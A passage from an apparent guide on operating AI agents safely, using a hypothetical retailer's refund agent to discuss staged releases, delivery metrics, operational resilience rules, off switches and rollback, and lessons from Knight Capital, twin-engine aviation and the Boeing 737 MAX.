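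A model update can make the whole record out of date, because the retailer's evidence comes from a particular model with particular instructions, tools and permissions. A new model may handle an unusual complaint quite differently, even if it is better on average. The retailer should therefore keep the model version fixed where its supplier allows, and treat a new version as a new release. It can first run the new model on old complaints, which takes hours, and then repeat the staged rollout.

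If the supplier replaces the model every three months, a 30-day trial takes up a third of each version's life. A retailer that can't test and release changes quickly will either fall behind or skip the tests.

### Whether fast teams are also stable teams

Software teams have argued for years about whether frequent releases cause more failures. The largest body of evidence comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), Google's survey programme on software delivery. It grew out of surveys that began in 2013, and it joined Google Cloud in 2018. It now uses five measures, up from four, according to *DORA 2025*, a review by Harvey, the programme's lead.

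| Measure | What it records | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time for changes | Time from a developer submitting a change to its release | Throughput |
| Deployment frequency | How often the team releases | Throughput |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Time to recover from a release that needs immediate repair | Throughput |
| Change fail rate | Share of releases that need immediate repair | Instability |
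| Rework rate | Share of releases that the team made unplanned, because of an incident | Instability |

Before AI, the DORA research programme's best-known finding was that speed and stability go together. Gene Kim, who worked on the 2013 survey, recalls in the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) that many companies at the time dared to release only once a year, after hundreds of manual steps. The survey suggested that smaller and much more frequent releases were more reliable. DORA still calls the trade-off between speed and stability a "myth". Its evidence in 2025 was that two groups of teams, about 40% of respondents, did well on both.

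This shows that a team can be fast and stable, but not that going faster makes a team more stable. Skilled engineers and good automated tests could produce both speed and stability. In the same survey, another 15% of respondents worked in teams that were stable and productive but released more slowly than most. The programme cites one group as a warning about speed without stability, but describes that group's throughput as low.

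AI complicated the finding. In 2024, the programme estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% rise in instability. In the 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, those who used AI more reported higher throughput, but they also still reported more instability. The 2025 estimates use a different scale, so the size of the improvement in throughput is unclear. Harvey told TechTarget he wasn't surprised that throughput improved first, because under pressure to move faster "stability kind of comes second".

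The programme found no evidence that AI makes up for more failures by helping teams fix them faster. It tested this by checking whether instability did less harm where people used AI more. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout.

The 2025 results are mostly about assistants that suggest code or answer questions. In the survey, 61% of respondents said they never let an AI agent work in the background without direct supervision. The survey is therefore a poor guide to what happens when agents write and release most changes.

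The DORA research programme's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) is a guide to calculating the financial return on AI, and it adds less evidence than its title might suggest. According to *How can engineering leaders calculate the return on their AI investments?*, it combines the programme's 2025 findings with a calculator that allows for a dip in productivity during early adoption. Google Cloud, which sells AI tools, describes the dip as a "tuition cost" to budget for. A failing AI project would cause the same dip, so a company should decide beforehand how long it will wait for productivity to recover.

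A blog post about the report, *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), cites a model in which the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% after a team adopts AI. If the team also went from 100 changes a month to 200, its monthly failures would rise from 5 to 12. The post also cites a 242% rise in incidents per pull request and a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. Both could be true of the same teams only if their pull requests fell by about half, so the figures probably come from different data.

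### Practices that may reduce the damage

According to the programme, the instability arises because AI increases the number of changes while the systems for testing and releasing them stay the same. If so, teams can reduce the instability by improving those systems.

The simplest remedy is to release small changes. Suppose each change has a 2% chance of causing a failure. A release that combines ten of them has about an 18% chance of failing, and the team then has ten possible causes to check. Releasing them separately won't prevent the faults, but the team will know which change to reverse and can keep the other nine. AI makes it harder to keep changes small, because an agent can write a very large change as easily as a small one. *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there* (Sev, 2026) summarises the 2025 survey as finding that teams working in small batches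 had less friction and better product performance, and recommends frequent saves and reliable rollback as a safety net.

Automated tests help because, unlike a reviewer, they can keep up with an agent. For the refund agent, the retailer could keep a few hundred old complaints with known correct answers and run every new version on them. CrowdStrike's experience suggests including cases that ordinary traffic rarely produces.

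*Loosely coupled* systems have parts that one team can change, test and release without waiting for another. If the refund agent and the payment system are loosely coupled, the retailer can reword the agent's instructions without touching payments, and a bad instruction can't break the payment cap. Kim's foreword describes a trial of generative AI at Adidas. Teams with loosely coupled systems and fast feedback reported productivity gains of 20% to 30%, while teams that depended on the company's central planning software saw little or no gain.

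The Adidas example comes from a book that Kim co-wrote, and the company didn't assign teams to one kind of system or the other at random. Adidas's measures of productivity included the number of code changes, which is an unreliable guide to output. Loose coupling is still a sensible choice for an agent, because it also limits how far a failure can spread.

### Where the work waits

When agents write code faster, work can queue at another stage, such as review. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a report from JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, in which teams described pressure on reviews and concerns about reliability. Amazon's reported rule that senior engineers must sign off some AI-assisted changes would add to the review queue.

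CircleCI, which runs automated tests for software teams, has data on what its customers' systems do, so it doesn't have to rely on what people say about them. Developers usually write a change on a *feature branch*, a separate copy of the code, and then merge it into the *main branch*, the shared version that their company releases. A *workflow* is one automated sequence of tests and other steps on either branch.

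In February 2026, Powell and Schmitt (2026) reported for CircleCI that average daily workflow runs had risen 59% in a year, with almost all of the growth among the busiest teams. Main-branch workflows succeeded only 70.8% of the time. According to CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026), that rate had risen to 76.7% by the second quarter but was still below the mid-80% range of 2023 and 2024.

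*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, in CircleCI's newsletter (Confident Commit, 2026), has the newest figures, which cover more than 22 million workflows from August 2026. It reports that tests were succeeding more often and teams were repairing failures sooner. Since the first quarter, the number of feature-branch workflows active on a typical day had risen 40%, compared with 17% on main branches. The median main-branch workflow still ran about 1.7 times a day, while the busiest 5% ran 10.4 times as often as the median, up from 9.1 times in the previous quarter.

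CircleCI suggests that teams are starting more work than they finish, and explains the cost with *Little's law*, which the operations researcher John Little published in 1961:

**average time to finish = work in progress ÷ work finished per period**

If a team has 20 changes in progress and finishes 10 a week, each change takes two weeks. If agents let the team work on 40 at once but it still finishes 10 a week, each takes four weeks. Similarly, if 60 refunds are waiting in the retailer's approval queue and clerks clear 20 an hour, customers wait about three hours, however quickly the agent prepared the requests.

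The queue is a plausible explanation, but CircleCI's figures don't establish it. *More code, less delivery*, a critique of the company's first report of the year, points out that a workflow run is not a release. It also found that the top 5% of teams had an average run time of 6 seconds, which is hardly long enough for a meaningful test, and that one team apparently ran 130,000 workflows a day. More runs on feature branches could also mean that agents are testing the same change repeatedly, rather than that unfinished work is piling up. CircleCI sells testing services, so it benefits if companies decide that testing is their bottleneck.

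Some companies do make more code changes with AI. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the rise led Spotify to review its quality controls and change its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity. This fits the idea that these systems have to grow with the volume of code changes, but it is one company's account of itself.

### What surveys and correlations cannot show

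The DORA research programme describes its survey as a snapshot and says its data can't explain why throughput improved while instability didn't. AI may cause the instability by producing more and larger changes. But teams with unstable systems may turn to AI because they are overwhelmed, or managers who push hard for speed may cause both the AI use and the instability. The programme tries to compare people in similar circumstances, but it can only adjust for factors it has measured.

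People are also poor judges of their own speed. The programme cites a METR study in which AI tools slowed developers by 19%, while the developers believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient. Survey answers can change sharply from year to year. In a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26%, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The tools improved over that period, so changed expectations or a different mix of respondents probably explain much of the fall.

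CircleCI's records don't rely on self-reporting, but they don't show why the busiest teams release more. Those teams may use AI well, or they may have already had better tests and simpler systems before they started using it.

The retailer can get better evidence from its own agent, because a staged rollout needs only random assignment to become an experiment. If the retailer chooses at random which 5% of complaints go to the new version, the two groups will be alike except for the version that handled them, and any difference in errors or waiting times that is too large to be chance must come from the change. If it gives the new version only easy complaints, it can't tell whether a difference comes from the version or from the complaints.

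It is harder to test whether frequent releases are themselves safer. The retailer could randomly assign changes to be released singly or in a weekly batch, then compare failures and repair times. With one refund agent and a few changes a month, it would wait years for a clear answer, while a company with hundreds of teams could have one within a few months.

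## Operational resilience: keeping the service running when the agent fails

However carefully the retailer releases its agent, someone will eventually have to switch it off, perhaps because it is paying false claims. Customers will still want refunds while the agent is off. *Operational resilience* is an organisation's ability to keep a service running through such a failure, or to restore it before the disruption does serious harm.

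Prevention makes failures less likely, and security does the same for failures that attackers cause, for example by testing the refund agent with hostile complaints. Disaster recovery gets a broken system working again, for example by restoring the agent's previous version. Operational resilience also covers the time between the failure and the recovery, when the agent is off and somebody else has to pay the refunds.

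The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks and insurers, defines resilience broadly in *Operational resilience* (2021). A resilient firm prevents disruption as far as it can, adapts to keep its services going during an incident, returns to normal promptly, and learns from incidents and near misses. The PRA assumes that disruptions will sometimes leave firms unable to provide their services for a period. That assumption suits agents, because a deployer can't reliably estimate how often an agent will fail.

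Organisations outside banking have this problem too. Liz Oakes, of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, pointed out in May 2026 that recent major incidents had also affected UK retailers and vehicle manufacturers.

### The UK regulators' method

The PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published their rules in March 2021. The rules came into force on 31 March 2022, and firms had until 31 March 2025 to comply fully. Firms have to take four steps.

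First, a firm names its important services. Each must have identifiable users outside the firm, and its disruption could cause serious harm. The FCA's *Building operational resilience* (2021) cites access to an online mortgage account as an example of a single service, while "mortgages" is a collection of services. For the retailer, the important service is paying refunds, and the agent is only one way of providing it.

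Second, the firm sets an *impact tolerance* for each service, the largest disruption it can accept. The tolerance must include a length of time and may include other measures, such as the number of delayed transactions. The FCA wants firms to set it at the point where customers would suffer "intolerable harm", meaning harm from which they can't easily recover. Firms must assume the disruption has already happened and ignore its cause and probability. The tolerance must also hold at the busiest times. It applies to a single disruption, unlike an error budget.

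Third, the firm maps the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that each service needs, including those of its suppliers. It updates the map at least once a year.

Fourth, the firm tests whether it could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. The PRA wants some of these to be bad enough that the firm expects to exceed the tolerance, so that managers know where the limit is.

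A service can fail while it is still running. Under the PRA's approach, a service that runs on unreliable data is outside its tolerance, and suspending it may do less harm than continuing. This especially matters for agents, which often fail by doing the wrong thing quickly. If the refund agent pays every false claim within seconds, the retailer's service is disrupted even though no customer is waiting.

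The FCA's *Operational resilience*, a review of firms' preparations before the 2025 deadline, found that many firms gave little reason for the tolerances they had chosen and measured them mainly in time. These findings come largely from firms' own assessments, so they don't show whether the rules have shortened disruptions.

The rules predate AI agents. In her 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She considered it unrealistic to rely on a person to check every action an agent takes, and raised the possibility of switches that would stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, described the speech as a potential shift for the Bank, which had insisted for years that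 existing frameworks were sufficient. Breeden posed questions but announced no rules, so for now firms have to work out for themselves how to apply the 2021 method to agents.

### How long refunds can continue without the agent

If the retailer switches off the agent, staff will need 100 hours a day to process 2,000 refunds at 3 minutes each. If five trained staff can each spend 8 hours a day on refunds, they will process 800 a day and the backlog will grow by 1,200 a day.

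Suppose also that the retailer sets its impact tolerance at 3,600 waiting refunds, with no customer waiting more than five days. With a backlog of 3,600, the retailer would owe customers about $144,000. At 800 refunds a day, the last customer in that queue would wait four and a half days. For most people, waiting that long for $40 is inconvenient but isn't what the FCA means by intolerable harm, so this tolerance is a business decision. The retailer might set a shorter limit for large refunds.

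The time available is a simple division:

**days until the tolerance is reached = largest acceptable backlog ÷ (refunds arriving per day − refunds handled per day without the agent)**

| Situation | Handled per day without the agent | Backlog growth per day | Days until 3,600 are waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five trained staff | 800 | 1,200 | 3 |
| Eight trained staff | 1,280 | 720 | 5 |
| Five staff out of practice, at 6 minutes a refund | 400 | 1,600 | 2¼ |
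| Five trained staff, after the second country doubles demand | 800 | 3,200 | Just over 1 |
| Five trained staff, plus a fixed rule that pays 1,200 simple refunds | 2,000 | 0 | Never |

The fixed rule is ordinary software that might refund any unopened item once the warehouse has scanned it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend this kind of *graceful degradation*, in which part of a system keeps working when the rest fails. The FCA accepts a reduced service if the firm has checked that it is safe and better than no service. If 60% of refunds are simple enough for the rule, five clerks can handle the rest indefinitely. The rule must not depend on the agent or its model, or it will fail at the same time.

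An off switch is usable only if the work can go on without the agent. Suppose a manager notices odd refunds on the first day of a sale, and nobody is trained to take over from the agent. The manager must either let suspicious payments continue or stop all refunds, and will be tempted to wait for more evidence. Under the tighter limits, the agent can pay out up to $1,000 each minute the manager waits.

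With five trained staff available, a false alarm does little harm. If the manager stops the agent for two hours at peak, 720 refund requests arrive and the staff clear 200, so 520 customers wait longer. The manager can therefore stop the agent on suspicion and investigate afterwards.

After a restart, the disruption continues while the agent clears the backlog. The FCA therefore distinguishes an impact tolerance from a *recovery time objective*, which is the longest a firm allows to restore a system. Firms commonly set this objective well within the tolerance to leave time for the backlog.

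The retailer's safety limits would slow its recovery. The agent's daily budget of $100,000 leaves only $20,000 above normal spending, enough for about 500 extra refunds a day. The agent alone would need more than a week to clear 3,600. If the five staff keep helping, they and the agent could finish in about three days. Raising the budget would speed this up, but it would also increase the possible loss from an agent that has just failed. The retailer should decide in advance how far the budget may rise and who can approve the increase.

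### Stopping the agent and revoking its credentials

The off switch has to both end the agent's task and revoke its credentials, because doing only one can allow harm to continue.

Suppose the refund agent has just sent the payment system instructions for 30 bad refunds, which haven't been processed yet. If an operator ends the task, the agent stops making decisions, but the 30 instructions remain valid. If the operator only revokes the agent's payment credential, the agent keeps running and may use a different credential to email customers promising refunds. The payment system may also still pay the 30 refunds it has already accepted.

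OpenAI recommends that organisations stop issuing new credentials, end the affected tasks and sessions, and tell the systems that rely on the old credentials to reject them. Staff should then check that the work the agent had already passed on has stopped. The retailer could begin by having the payment system reject the agent's requests and hold its unpaid refunds, because money leaves through that system. If a revocation fails, short-lived credentials still provide some protection, as long as the agent can't renew them.

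Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause errors. If the agent has paid a refund but not yet marked the order as refunded, a clerk who takes over may pay it again. The payment system's cap, set at the order's price, should therefore apply to the total refunded on that order.

OpenAI advises responders to revoke the narrowest authority that is causing the problem, so that useful work can continue. Suppose the photo-inspection agent starts reporting damage in every picture, and 400 complaints a day include photos. The retailer can send those 400 to its clerks, who have time for 800, and let the refund agent handle the rest. If nobody knows the cause, it is safer to stop the whole agent and restore its functions one at a time.

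OpenAI also wants deployers to document who responds to an incident, how to stop unsafe work and what has to happen before the agent resumes. It is particularly important to set the restart conditions in advance, because a growing backlog will pressure managers to restart the agent before anyone has found the fault.

### Restoring an earlier version and repairing records

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that operators can return to one that behaved well. For the refund agent, a version has to include the model, the instructions, the list of tools, the permissions and the agent's memory. Restoring last week's instructions won't help if an attacker's text is still in the memory. The retailer would also have to clear the memory or restore a copy from before the attack.

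If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the retailer no longer has a complete earlier version. The retailer should find out when the supplier will withdraw each model, and test a replacement before then. An old version may also apply an outdated returns policy, so someone has to check its instructions before it starts issuing refunds again.

Restoring the agent doesn't correct the records it has changed. Suppose a faulty version of a retailer's agent wrongly marked 300 orders as refunded between Monday and Wednesday. If the retailer restores Monday's copy of the database, it loses three days of genuine orders. It would do better to correct the 300 records individually, but that requires a log showing which version handled each order and what the record contained before. Until staff have found the affected orders, they should check actual payments before relying on an order's status.

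### Drills and lost skills

The PRA lists three kinds of test: paper exercises, simulations and tests on live systems. It expects firms that change their operations more often to test more often, which would apply to a retailer that regularly updates its agent's model and instructions. The FCA advises firms to make their tests gradually more severe by removing more resources or lengthening the disruption.

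The retailer could begin by talking through an agent failure, then switch the agent off for two hours on a quiet morning while clerks take over. A later drill could last a full day or take place without the agent's logs. Staff should record how long the last payment took to stop, whether any old credential still worked, how many minutes each refund took by hand and how large the backlog grew. A test on live systems can disrupt the service, so the retailer needs to be able to end the drill early.

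OpenAI recommends running drills before giving an agent broad autonomy, including drills for a compromised tool and for an attempted transfer of sensitive data. A drill that only covers a power failure would not test either scenario.

Firms tend to practise restoring a failed system rather than working without it. The FCA distinguishes recovery plans, which restore the system, from response plans, which cover the period until it returns. It found limited evidence that firms had tested their response plans. The retailer would make the same mistake if it practised restarting the agent but never asked its clerks to handle a day's refunds without it.

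Clerks who no longer process routine refunds will probably get slower and forget how to handle unusual cases. How quickly this happens is uncertain, but the retailer can find out by timing its drills.

Checking the 100 large refunds a day already gives the clerks about 5 hours of practice. If one clerk always checks them, the other four get none, so the retailer should rotate the work. Each of the five could also spend an hour a week processing ordinary refunds without the agent's help, at a total cost of $125 a week. These decisions would provide an independent check on the agent's.

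Trained staff also leave. The FCA reports that firms that had mapped their services before the coronavirus pandemic could identify key workers more quickly and were in a much stronger position. The retailer's map should therefore name the people who can process refunds, and managers should update it when someone changes jobs.

### Many agents, one supplier

The retailer's refund agent, photo-inspection agent and customer chat agent may all use the same company's model. If that company has an outage, all three stop together, and the retailer may discover it has counted the same five staff as the backup for each. If two of them answer customers' messages, the other three can clear only 480 refunds a day, and the backlog reaches the tolerance in less than two and a half days. The FCA warns that harm can build faster when several services depend on one shared resource.

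A major cloud outage in October 2025 affected numerous financial firms at once, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The failure was in cloud services rather than an AI model, but agents can depend on both. Suppliers often cause problems in ordinary times too. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) covers the first annual report under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which is unrelated to Google's DORA survey programme.

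This EU resilience regulation gives authorities direct oversight of technology suppliers that are critical to finance. The authorities identified these suppliers partly from the registers of technology contracts that financial firms keep, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. By July 2026 the authorities had designated 19, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026). On 2 December 2026, officials meeting in Paris indicated that specialist AI developers would probably come under direct supervision too, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

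The UK has a similar regime. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as the first four suppliers. Oversight began on 13 July. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee welcomed the choices but said the government might later need to add specific AI firms.

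Supervision may make a supplier more reliable, but UK financial firms remain responsible for their own contingency plans and for staying within their tolerances when a supplier fails. The retailer is outside both regimes, so it has to use contracts to get what it needs, such as prompt notice of outages and model withdrawals.

A second model supplier can help if the retailer prepares for the switch. A clean record with one model doesn't show that another will be reliable, so the retailer could test the second model by always sending 5% of complaints to a version of the agent that uses it. The retailer also needs to check whether both suppliers run on the same cloud, since one outage could stop both. A second model doesn't help if the payment system fails or if the same hostile complaint works against both models.

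### Whether spare capacity cancels the savings

A finance director could reasonably object that the retailer bought the agent to avoid paying clerks. With clerks paid $25 an hour, the agent saves $2,375 a day before its own cost, even though clerks still check the large refunds. If the retailer kept enough clerks on standby to handle all 2,000 refunds, it would save nothing.

Even five people with no other work would cost $1,000 a day, of which only $125 would pay for useful checks. The other $875 would use up more than a third of the savings.

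The objection is much weaker if the five clerks normally do other jobs. Their weekly practice costs about $18 a day, less than 1% of the savings. The retailer also loses up to $1,000 a day of their usual work, but only during an outage. The fixed rule for simple refunds costs money to build and maintain but needs no clerks on standby.

How much reserve the retailer needs depends on how long the agent might be off. With no reserve, the backlog would reach 3,600 refunds in 1.8 days, so a retailer confident of restoring the agent within a day could manage without one. For an outage of ten days, roughly the time it took to restore nearly all of CrowdStrike's Windows installations, the reserve would need to handle 1,640 refunds a day. That would take more than ten full-time clerks, or five clerks and the fixed rule.

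The UK method makes it easier to set a tolerance because it ignores probability, but it is less helpful for deciding which outages to pay to prepare for, since the retailer still has to judge which ones are plausible enough. A year without an outage is weak evidence that the retailer can cut the reserve, especially if it has since moved more agents to the same supplier.

Some agents do work that no available staff could take over, such as answering customers at night in ten languages. If such an agent fails, the deployer has to offer a simpler service or suspend it. Before coming to depend on the agent, the deployer should find out how long customers would accept that.

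## How finance, aviation and self-driving cars handled the same trade-off

Before organisations had AI agents, brokers let software trade shares without a person approving each order, airlines flew twin-engine aircraft hours from the nearest airport, and technology companies put driverless cars on public roads. Each wanted to go faster or further, or to cut costs, and had to satisfy a regulator first.

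### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares. Its automated system, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the system's failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its developers wrote new code for SMARS and reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't retest Power Peg.

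Technicians began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, but missed one of the eight, and nobody checked their work. On 1 August, seven servers handled orders correctly, but on the eighth the reused setting started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter to stop it. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

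Staff could have caught the fault before the market opened. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but their monitoring tool didn't display the account's limit and couldn't block orders. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then started running Power Peg too.

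Installing the code in stages probably didn't help reveal the fault, because no orders used the new setting until 1 August. CrowdStrike's earlier updates didn't reveal its fault either, because none of them used the part that later failed.

The account that received the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute, so an enforced limit would have stopped the trading in about a second. Knight might have needed a higher limit because the account also held other positions. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped the trading within a minute, and Knight would have lost about $7 million if losses had stayed in proportion to the size of the positions.

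### The market access rule

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of failure. It adopted the market access rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. The rule applies to brokers that send orders directly to an exchange, whether for customers or themselves.

A broker's systems must check every order before it reaches the market. They must block orders that would take a customer, or the whole firm, over a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones.

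The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires brokers to keep these checks under their "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. Without this requirement, a customer in a hurry could loosen the checks on its own orders. Each year, the broker must review whether the checks work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

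In return, brokers could keep trading at software speed, without a person approving each order. Comparing an order with a few stored numbers takes far less time than asking a person. Automated trading continued under the rule, although Markets Media calls compliance a "delicate balancing act" for hedge funds, which need exhaustive checks that don't slow their trades. It is harder to establish how many failures the rule has prevented, because brokers have little reason to publicise errors that their own limits blocked.

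Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the loss itself already gave Knight a much larger financial reason to avoid the failure. The SEC brought this case against the firm, not any individual.

The yearly certification didn't prevent the failure. Knight's chief executive had signed one in March 2012, after eight senior employees signed similar statements. He certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error, but the reviews behind the certificate were also poor. Knight's reviewers had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.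 Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million by using test data left over from a weekend exercise. It responded by fixing that desk's system.

The market access rule requires a whole industry to limit losses, much as the retailer did with its cap, rate limit and budget. It also requires firms to control those limits themselves. The retailer should likewise control its own limits rather than leave them to the agent's supplier or to the team that wants faster refunds.

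Brokers also need a way to make exceptions. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that supervises US brokers day to day, recommends checking that temporary increases in credit limits end automatically, and training traders on when to release an order that a "soft block" has held. The retailer should likewise check that its temporary exceptions end automatically. Its yearly review should start with what the agent could do if it ignored every instruction, and only then look at the list of controls.

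### How twin-engine aircraft earned longer routes

An aircraft with two engines can fly on one, but it then needs to reach an airport before the other fails. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore used to keep twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of a suitable airport at single-engine speed. Airlines wanted to fly further from airports because direct routes save time and fuel. As engines became more reliable, the FAA let them do so in steps, under a programme called ETOPS, now short for "extended operations".

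In 1977, the FAA first allowed twin-engine airplanes in the Caribbean to fly up to 75 minutes from an airport. For longer limits, it required evidence of how often the airplane's type of engine shut down in flight (FAA, *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes*, 2007).

| Longest flight to an airport on one engine | Year introduced | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance that the second engine fails on the way |
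|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1985 | About 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 240 minutes, in certain areas | 2007 | 0.01 | 1 in 25,000 |

The limit of 0.01 is in the current regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile. The last column is the shutdown rate multiplied by the hours flown on one engine, on the assumption that the first failure doesn't make the second more likely. On that assumption, each extension reduced the risk on the longest permitted diversion, because the FAA tightened the reliability requirement by more than it lengthened the diversion.

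The FAA normally required a combination of aircraft and engine to have 250,000 engine-hours of service before assessing it. The airline also needed a year's experience with that combination before flying 120 minutes from an airport, and another year at 120 minutes before flying 180. This is graduated autonomy with a numerical requirement for each step, although the FAA could shorten the wait for an airline that offered equivalent evidence.

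About half of the programme's requirements assume that something will go wrong anyway. An airline must plan each route around airports that are open and have suitable weather, and carry enough fuel to reach one in the worst case. The hold's fire-suppression system must last for the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes. These precautions also help in emergencies unrelated to the engines, such as when a passenger falls ill or the cabin loses pressure. The retailer's trained clerks and its fixed rule for simple refunds serve a similar purpose.

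Extended flights by twin-engine aircraft grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the rate of engine shutdowns fell by more than half. The FAA gives much of the credit to the programme that permitted these flights, because manufacturers and airlines had to find and fix the cause of each shutdown to keep their permission. Engines on three- and four-engine aircraft also became more reliable. The FAA attributes part of that improvement to the same programme, but it may also mean that engines would have become more reliable without the programme.

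Manufacturers monitor the shutdown rate across all aircraft of a type worldwide. Each airline monitors its own fleet, investigates every shutdown and reports what it has done about the cause. The FAA can shorten the permitted distance or withdraw permission.

A small airline can exceed the limit through bad luck. In the FAA's example, ten aircraft fly 73,000 engine-hours in a year, so a single shutdown gives a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, above the limit of 0.01. A fleet of 100 aircraft could have seven shutdowns in a year and stay below it. The FAA therefore doesn't withdraw an airline's permission for a high rate alone; it first looks for a common cause. The retailer would have the same difficulty with large refunds. If it tolerates one serious error in 10,000 and pays 3,000 large refunds a month, one error puts that month over the limit. Over a year, the same limit allows three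 errors.

In April 2018, the FAA reduced how far some Boeing 787s were allowed to fly from an airport. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) explains that, on these aircraft, the failure of one Rolls-Royce engine made the failure of the other more likely. Pilots normally increase the remaining engine's thrust after a shutdown, and long periods at high thrust could make certain blades vibrate until they cracked. AINonline's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018) reports that the FAA cut the limit from 330 minutes of flying time to 140. The directive took effect on the day it was published, without the usual comment period.

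Agents can fail together in the same way. If the retailer's refund agent stops and customers turn to the chat agent, the extra traffic may overload that agent.

The FAA also has a route for aircraft with no service record, which it introduced for the Boeing 777. The manufacturer must show that the new aircraft is free of the design flaws that caused trouble in earlier ones. The aircraft must pass demanding ground and flight tests, and the manufacturer must report and fix problems quickly during its first period in service. This route probably suits AI agents better than the year-long wait, because a supplier may replace a model within months. The retailer could add every complaint that an earlier version mishandled to its standing tests, and check more of a new version's refunds in the first few weeks.

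### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has too few staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so for more than 50 years it has let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. These employees know the product best, and the manufacturer gets its approvals sooner, but they work for the company whose aircraft they are judging.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a sensor gave false readings to new flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one. On the first flight, it pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to bring it back up.

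*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, examines how the aircraft was approved. The FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. In several cases, Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew important safety information and didn't pass it on, because no rule required them to. In an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, 39% of these employees said they had experienced "undue pressure".

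These figures don't prove that delegation caused the crashes, since manufacturers often did more than 90% of certification work during a period in which US airlines had only one passenger death in nine years. The committee criticised the FAA for delegating tasks it should have kept, especially for new and safety-critical features. The DOT Office of Inspector General, the US transport department's internal watchdog, found that weaknesses in the established process led the FAA to significantly misunderstand MCAS, even though both Boeing and the FAA had followed that process.

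Boeing was prosecuted as a company over the crashes, but this case ended without a conviction. Prosecutors alleged that it had deceived regulators about the flight-control system. In November 2025, a judge dismissed the charge at the government's request, under a deal in which Boeing agreed to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion. Fortune (2025) reports that the deal lets Boeing choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the judge said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but that he had no authority to reject it. Victims' families appealed, and the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, ruled against them in March 2026.

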